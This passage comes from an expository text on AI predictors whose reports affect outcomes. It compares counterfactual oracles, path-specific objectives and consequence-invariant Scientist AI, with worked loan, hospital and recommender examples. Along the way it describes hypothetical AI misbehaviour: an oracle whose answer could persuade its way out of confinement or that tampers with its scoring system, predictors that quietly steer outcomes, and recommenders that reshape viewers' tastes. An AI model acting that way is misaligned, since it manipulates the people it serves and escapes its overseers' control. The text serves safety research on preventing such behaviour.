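The evidence so far mostly supports the reply for simple learners. Gradient descent without an outer loop almost always passed the tests of Krueger and colleagues, and the clear cases of learned steering came from procedures that rewarded influence. But none of those learners could have reasoned about its own effects, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a predictor that could. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to others, which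 is some evidence that habits of influence can spread. This makes it riskier to use a chatbot trained on user ratings as a forecaster, even if nobody rewarded its forecasts for their effects.

A more direct test would be to train a capable model only on records it can't affect, then ask it questions that each have two self-fulfilling answers, one much easier to predict than the other. Researchers could tell the model in half the trials that someone will act on its answer, and in the other half that nobody will see it. If the model favoured the easier answer only when told someone would act on it, that would be evidence that it steers outcomes even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

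## Giving the predictor no stake in its effects

The simplest way to keep a predictor's influence out of its training is to train it once on old records and then freeze it. But old records go out of date, and newer ones contain the effects of earlier reports. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a way to learn from current cases without those effects. In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

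### Scoring the reports that nobody reads

For the bank's applicant, the design would work like this:

1. The oracle reports a probability of default.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the report, which it does rarely, say once in a hundred cases.
3. If the report survives, the system ends the oracle's episode with a reward of zero, and only then shows the report to the bank.
4. If the device erases the report, nobody ever sees it. The bank charges its standard rate, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the stored report.

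Let $F$ be the outcome, $o$ the report and $E$ the erasure, with $I_E$ equal to 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The design relies on an independence condition, which must hold for every report $o$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F\mid E,o] = \mathbb{E}[F\mid E].$$

After an erasure, the expected outcome is the same whatever the report was. This restores the assumption behind proper scoring rules, so the best report is $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, which is 12% for the applicant. If the device erases 1% of reports, a report of $p$ has an expected squared loss of $0.01\,[0.12\times0.88+(p-0.12)^2]$, where $p$ affects only the second term, which measures fit.

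Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released from confinement, which would ordinarily bring the highest possible reward. Under the erasure scheme, that answer earns nothing. If someone reads it, the oracle's episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if nobody reads it, the answer can't persuade anyone. The argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the automated scoring system.

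In their experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. With a published forecast, each company earns 70% of what it would earn without one, plus 60% of the forecast. The trained network forecasts 6 for the company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, and publishing that forecast raises the company's profit to $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$. For a published forecast $x$ to come true for this company, it would have to satisfy $x=0.7\times6+0.6x$, which gives 10.5.

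The network's error on erased cases fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By the formula, the published forecasts miss by 30% of each company's baseline profit, so their squared error averages about 19 across the 26 companies. More training can't reduce this error, because the network already correctly predicts what it was trained to predict.

### What erasure costs

If the device erases 1% of reports, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored cases, and 1,000 users go without an answer. Erasing more reports speeds up learning but leaves more users without help.

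The scored cases are at least representative. The online post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as ordinary supervised learning in which, after the system answers, a random draw decides which cases become training data. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently in the cases used for training. A model trained on old records might behave differently once deployed, because it may be able to tell the two situations apart.

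*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes simulating erasures only inside the model that the oracle uses to compute its answer. No user goes without a report, but the oracle gets no fresh data on what happens without one. For example, if a bank has scored every applicant for ten years, its records may contain nobody who borrowed at the standard rate for applicants without a score.

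The forecast also depends on what people do when they have no report. The intensive care unit described earlier gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, that care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. If patients without a report get no extra care, the oracle reports 90%, these patients get the care, and 20% of them die. But a cautious unit might give extra care whenever a report is missing. The oracle would then correctly report 20%, the unit would withhold the care, and 90% would die. The oracle has no stake in the result in either case, so having no stake doesn't make a report safe to act on.

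The automated system must also be able to check the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A doctor who wanted forecasts for several treatments would have to try each one on some patients, even the treatments that looked dangerous.

They also propose a *low-bandwidth* oracle, which earns rewards for answers that people read but can only choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. The list limits the oracle's influence, but the oracle still has a stake in its effects. An oracle limited to answering "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" could still start a bank run.

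### Reports from other predictors

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The user wants $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1,E_2]$, the forecast for a world where nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is rewarded for reporting $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1]$, the forecast for a world where its own answer is erased and people may be acting on the second oracle's answer.

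A commenter on the online post pointed out that this could happen even if nobody asks twice. If several firms each build a counterfactual oracle and erase reports independently, each oracle will learn mostly from cases where the others' reports were public.

This makes a large difference for the ten lenders with identical predictors. The applicant's chance of default was $0.10+0.4\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average report, and a lender without a report charges the standard rate, which affects her as much as a report of 5%. If one lender's report disappears and the other nine publish $q$, she defaults with probability $0.102+0.36q$. When all ten predictors report $q$, their report matches this probability only if $q$ is 15.9%. The oracles would therefore report almost the same figure as a predictor trained to be accurate given its effects (16.7%), although their designers wanted 12%.

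The result is worse if the copies reason evidentially. A copy's own report is evidence about what the other nine have published, so the independence condition, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities, fails even though the erased report causes nothing. Each copy would minimise its expected squared loss by reporting 0%, just as it would without erasures. A shared random draw that erased all ten reports at once would restore the answer to 12%, but competing lenders would have to agree to go without scores for the same applicants.

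### Cutting the path through the user

Erasure blocks every route from the report to the outcome. A recommender can't work that way, since it gets clicks only if someone sees its recommendations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore block only the routes that pass through the *delicate state*, their term for whatever the designer wants to protect, such as a viewer's tastes. Writing a reward for this state is hard, and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A market price can also be delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

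Their causal graph has four kinds of node at each time step. For a video platform, these could be:

- the action, which is the video the platform recommends;
- the viewer's tastes, which are the delicate state;
- everything else about her situation that matters, such as what she has already watched;
- the reward, such as the minutes she watches.

Arrows run from the platform's action to the user's later tastes and later situation. Her tastes and situation also affect each other over time, and both affect the reward. The platform can therefore raise its reward by changing her tastes, either directly or through what she has watched. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows from the action and from her situation to her later tastes, and prove that this removes the incentive to control her tastes. Her tastes still affect the reward, but the action can no longer affect the reward through them.

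To compute the new objective, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate how the viewer's tastes, $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$, would develop after the default.
2. For each possible action $a$, simulate everything else as it would develop after $a$, but give the viewer the tastes from step 1.
3. Choose the action with the highest total reward in this mixed simulation.

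In their notation, this reward is $\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}$, where $\pi$ is the policy that the platform expects to follow afterwards.

Suppose a viewer shown a documentary would watch for 30 minutes today and 30 tomorrow. If shown an angry political video, she would watch for only 25 minutes today, but it would give her a taste for more, so she would watch for 50 minutes tomorrow. A platform that maximises total minutes picks the political video, by 75 to 60. Now suppose the platform treats the documentary as the default and counts tomorrow's minutes as if her tastes hadn't changed, which would be 30 whichever video she saw today. The political video then counts for 55 minutes against the documentary's 60, so the platform picks the documentary.

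If the political video held her for 35 minutes today, it would win by 65 to 60 and still change her tastes as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects, assuming that the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but withstands fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. If political videos usually hold attention a little longer than documentaries, the assumption looks doubtful for a platform with millions of viewers, because the viewers would all drift the same way.

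The designer also has to know the causal graph and how each part of it responds. Experiments can't supply all of this beyond a single time step. In the example, the mixed simulation requires the time the viewer would spend watching tomorrow if she had seen the political video but had the tastes of someone who had seen the documentary. Today's video affects tomorrow's viewing both through her tastes and in other ways, and no experiment can give one person both histories, so the designer has to get the answer from an assumed causal model.

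For the bank, the delicate state could be the interest rate, with "no score" as the default action. The objective then scores every report as if the bank had charged the standard rate, so the best report is 12%, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. The oracle learns this figure from real applicants charged the standard rate, whereas the path-specific objective calculates it from a model.

### Penalising changes in preference

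*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a related method, which uses a model learned from user behaviour to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change people's preferences. The designer defines which shifts are safe relative to a reference point, such as a user's initial preferences, and training penalises the recommender for departing from the safe shifts. In the paper's experiments, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones.

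This method can discourage the side effects that a path-specific objective ignores. The political video beats the documentary by 65 to 60, but a penalty of 10 for changing the viewer's tastes would make the platform choose the documentary. However, the penalty also gives the recommender a stake in her preferences. If the penalty is measured from her initial tastes and a friend gets her interested in politics, the recommender can lower the penalty by steering her back.

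Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. The paper argues that if the model predicts behaviour correctly, that is some reason to trust it. This evidence is limited, since a viewer may click on a video because she likes it or because it was at the top of the page.

### Training that ignores consequences

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and forecast events without pursuing goals. Its training objective would not depend on interaction with the real world. It could also forecast events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything, which again gives about 12% for the loan applicant. A separate check before release, called a *guardrail*, could withhold a forecast that would influence the world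 unethically, for example by swinging an election.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops part of this proposal into a list of formal requirements. It doesn't present a finished system, and it leaves open how to build the software that would prepare the data.

Each statement in the training data either records a fact that someone measured, computed or proved, or records that somebody said something. For example, "A newspaper wrote that the bank is sound" can be true even if the bank is about to fail. The predictor $Q$ learns from these data to approximate the *Bayesian posterior* $P_n$, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The training objective $J$ is zero only when $Q$ equals $P_n$.

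Under *consequence-invariant* training, developers also must not reward or rank a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This restriction applies to the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions. It rules out reinforcement learning on live outcomes, and it would stop the hospital from trying three versions on patients and keeping the most accurate. Developers may still train the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own reports. They can penalise it for disagreeing with $P_n$ about what will happen, but not for what its reports cause.

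The formal version uses relabellings of the future. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. If $\sigma Q$ is the predictor after relabelling, the objective must satisfy

$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q).$$

For any two predictors $Q$ and $Q'$, training must also be exactly as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$.

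Suppose an objective scored a predictor higher because deploying it made heads more likely. Relabelling would turn it into an equally accurate predictor that made tails more likely. The objective would score this second predictor lower, so the equation would fail.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time to illustrate what this prevents. If the predictor reports a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 by reporting 75% whenever it is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Starting from 0, the marker would get there in 20 steps on average, and every report would be correct, so no accuracy check would reveal the steering.

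Swapping left and right reveals the steering. A predictor that is itself unaffected by the swap must give a step right from −5 the same probability as a step left from +5, but the steering predictor gives the first 75% and the second 25%. The swap does not reveal a predictor that steers the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

This protection applies only where the prior treats different futures alike. A bank's failure and its survival differ in many ways and rarely have the same prior probability, so no simple relabelling exchanges them. Bengio and colleagues say the protection's strength depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse this. They also say that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the plain-language ban needs further study.

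### When several answers would come true

The 2026 design does not ask the predictor to imagine a world without its reports. It treats the release of a report as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q=q)$, and asks the predictor what would happen after it. The answers for different values of $q$ are the predictor's estimate of the response map. Separate software, the *scaffold*, then looks for a report that satisfies

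$$q = Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big).$$

This is the fixed-point condition $f(q)=q$, so the scaffold releases 16.7% for the loan applicant. The design is meant to give the predictor no stake in its effects, while the released reports still take them into account.

If several reports satisfy the condition, Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include calibration on the fixed data or a lower predicted chance of a specified harm. In the newspaper bank-run example, where reports of 10% and 90% were equally accurate, the scaffold publishes 10% if the designers have listed bank failures as a harm.

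This answers the worry about hidden goals in the predictor, as long as the predictor estimates the response map honestly. But the system as a whole still chooses whether the bank is likely to survive, using a value judgment its designers wrote down. This is better than leaving the choice to the scoring rule or the first guess, because depositors and regulators can read the criterion and object to it.

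An election is a harder case if either of two forecasts would make the candidate it favours win. A predicted-harm criterion cannot choose between the forecasts if the designers consider both results acceptable, and any rule that picks a winner interferes in the election. A predictor that treated the candidates symmetrically would also have no basis for choosing. The scaffold could pick a forecast at random, which would let chance decide the election, or it could publish nothing, as the 2025 guardrail would.

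When no report would come true, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing one that comes as close as possible. This could go badly in the earlier hospital example, where reporting a readmission risk of 30% or more triggers follow-up care that cuts the risk from 40% to 15%. A report just under 30% has the smallest error, just over ten points, but leaves the patient without the care. A report of 30% would get her the care, though it would be off by 15 points. With only a fixed-point criterion, the scaffold would release the report that leaves her worse off, so it would also need a criterion for harm.

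This all depends on the predictor's estimate of the response map, which ordinary records may not determine. In the earlier example of a bank whose reports depended only on debt, an applicant with a debt of 0.5 would default with probability 30% or 20% after a report of 0%, depending on which of two explanations was true. A predictor that gave them equal weight would answer 25%. That answer reflects the evidence, but the bank can't learn from it how much its reports influence defaults. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data. These would teach the predictor that reports can affect outcomes, but not how strongly these borrowers respond.

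### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the system releases a report, the guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm $H$ is with the report and without it. It withholds the report if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Suppose a bank has a 15% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. A self-fulfilling report of 90% raises the log-odds by 3.9, so a guardrail with $\alpha=1$ withholds it. The guardrail allows a self-fulfilling report of 10% because it lowers the log-odds.

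The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account. The restriction on training doesn't apply to it, because people specify $H$ and $\alpha$ openly. But it relies on withholding a report being the safe choice, which may not be true in an intensive care unit. Readers may also react to a missing report. If depositors know that the newspaper suppresses alarming forecasts, a missing forecast could start a bank run.

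The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is *dangerous* here if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and states that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\mathrm{bad}}\,R_{\mathrm{shell}}.$$

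$R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

The proof only averages over the bands, so the theorem gives only as much assurance as the arguments that these two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards harmful effects, and that $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so the guardrail must misjudge 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each error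 and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

They note that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent, and that the figure depends heavily on whether they are. One mistaken generalisation, such as underestimating the harm of flattery, could cause all 10,000 errors together. If 1% of predictors made that mistake, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number directly in practice, and that tests could show that a proposed value is too low but could not certify it on their own.

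The argument also covers hidden goals that training might produce by accident. A predictor with such a goal would still have to underestimate harm on many questions, so it would count among the dangerous predictors. But the theorem defines danger in terms of $P_n$, so it offers no protection against a hazard that doesn't show up in the data. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or groups of interacting predictors, and it separately assumes that the guardrail would keep total risk within the limit even if the predictor were perfect. Small increases in risk can add up, so a hundred reports that each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 could together raise its probability from 1% to 60%.

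### The three designs on one applicant

| Design | Report | What the figure means | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 12% | Chance of default if nobody sees the report | Real cases with erased reports |
| Path-specific objective | 12% | Chance of default at the standard rate | A causal model and a default action |
| Scientist AI (2026) | 16.7% | Chance of default once the bank has acted on the report | A learned response map and criteria for choosing among reports |

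Neither figure is misleading if the bank knows what it means. A report of 12% leads to a default probability of 14.8%, so a bank that took the 12% as a forecast of what will happen would underestimate the risk. The 16.7% figure avoids that problem, but the bank can't use it to work out how likely the applicant would be to default at a different interest rate.

The counterfactual figure is often more useful to a user who wants to prevent something. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that someone who asks about future risks wants the forecasts to be self-defeating. A city that asks where floods will do the most damage needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A fixed-point forecast already accounts for the city's response, so it may show a low risk in the places that most need new defences.

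A user choosing among several actions needs a forecast for each. The Scientist AI predictor suits this best because its training includes questions about interventions, so the bank could ask about every interest rate it is considering. A system trained on a path-specific objective picks an action instead of describing the alternatives. A counterfactual oracle can learn about an option only if somebody tries it after an erasure.

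### How consequences return

None of these designs controls everything that people do with the results. If the bank checks its published 12% reports against its records, it will find that 14.8% of those applicants defaulted. Its analysts may conclude that the oracle is biased and retrain it on published cases. Its reports would then move towards 16.7% and lose their counterfactual meaning. The analysts could avoid this by judging the oracle only on erased cases. With a path-specific objective, the equivalent mistake is to choose between recommenders by their live watch time, which includes any gain from changing viewers' tastes.

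Selection can also restore the stake more directly. A comment on the online post about counterfactual oracles describes a hypothetical training rule that scrambles the model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Each update depends only on the current episode, but over time the rule tends to leave a model whose behaviour makes later episodes succeed. The outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect.

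The 2026 paper allows developers to add observed deployment results to a later dataset as ordinary records. If the records include the reports, the next predictor can learn how people responded to them. If the records omit the reports, it will attribute the effects of the old reports to the applicants themselves. Training doesn't reward a predictor for these results in either case, but its reports still affect what its successor learns.

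Developers must also decide when to replace a predictor. As the paper describes it, consequence-invariant training excludes any process in which deployment outcomes influence the choice of future predictors. Read strictly, this would stop a hospital from replacing a predictor because patients had died. A hospital can't responsibly follow that rule, and a limited exception might add little risk. If the hospital trains 20 versions independently and keeps the one with the best live results, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most 20 times the bound for a single version. But if it trains the next 20 from the version it kept and repeats this every year, the bound no longer applies, because the later versions start from a model that the hospital selected for its effects.
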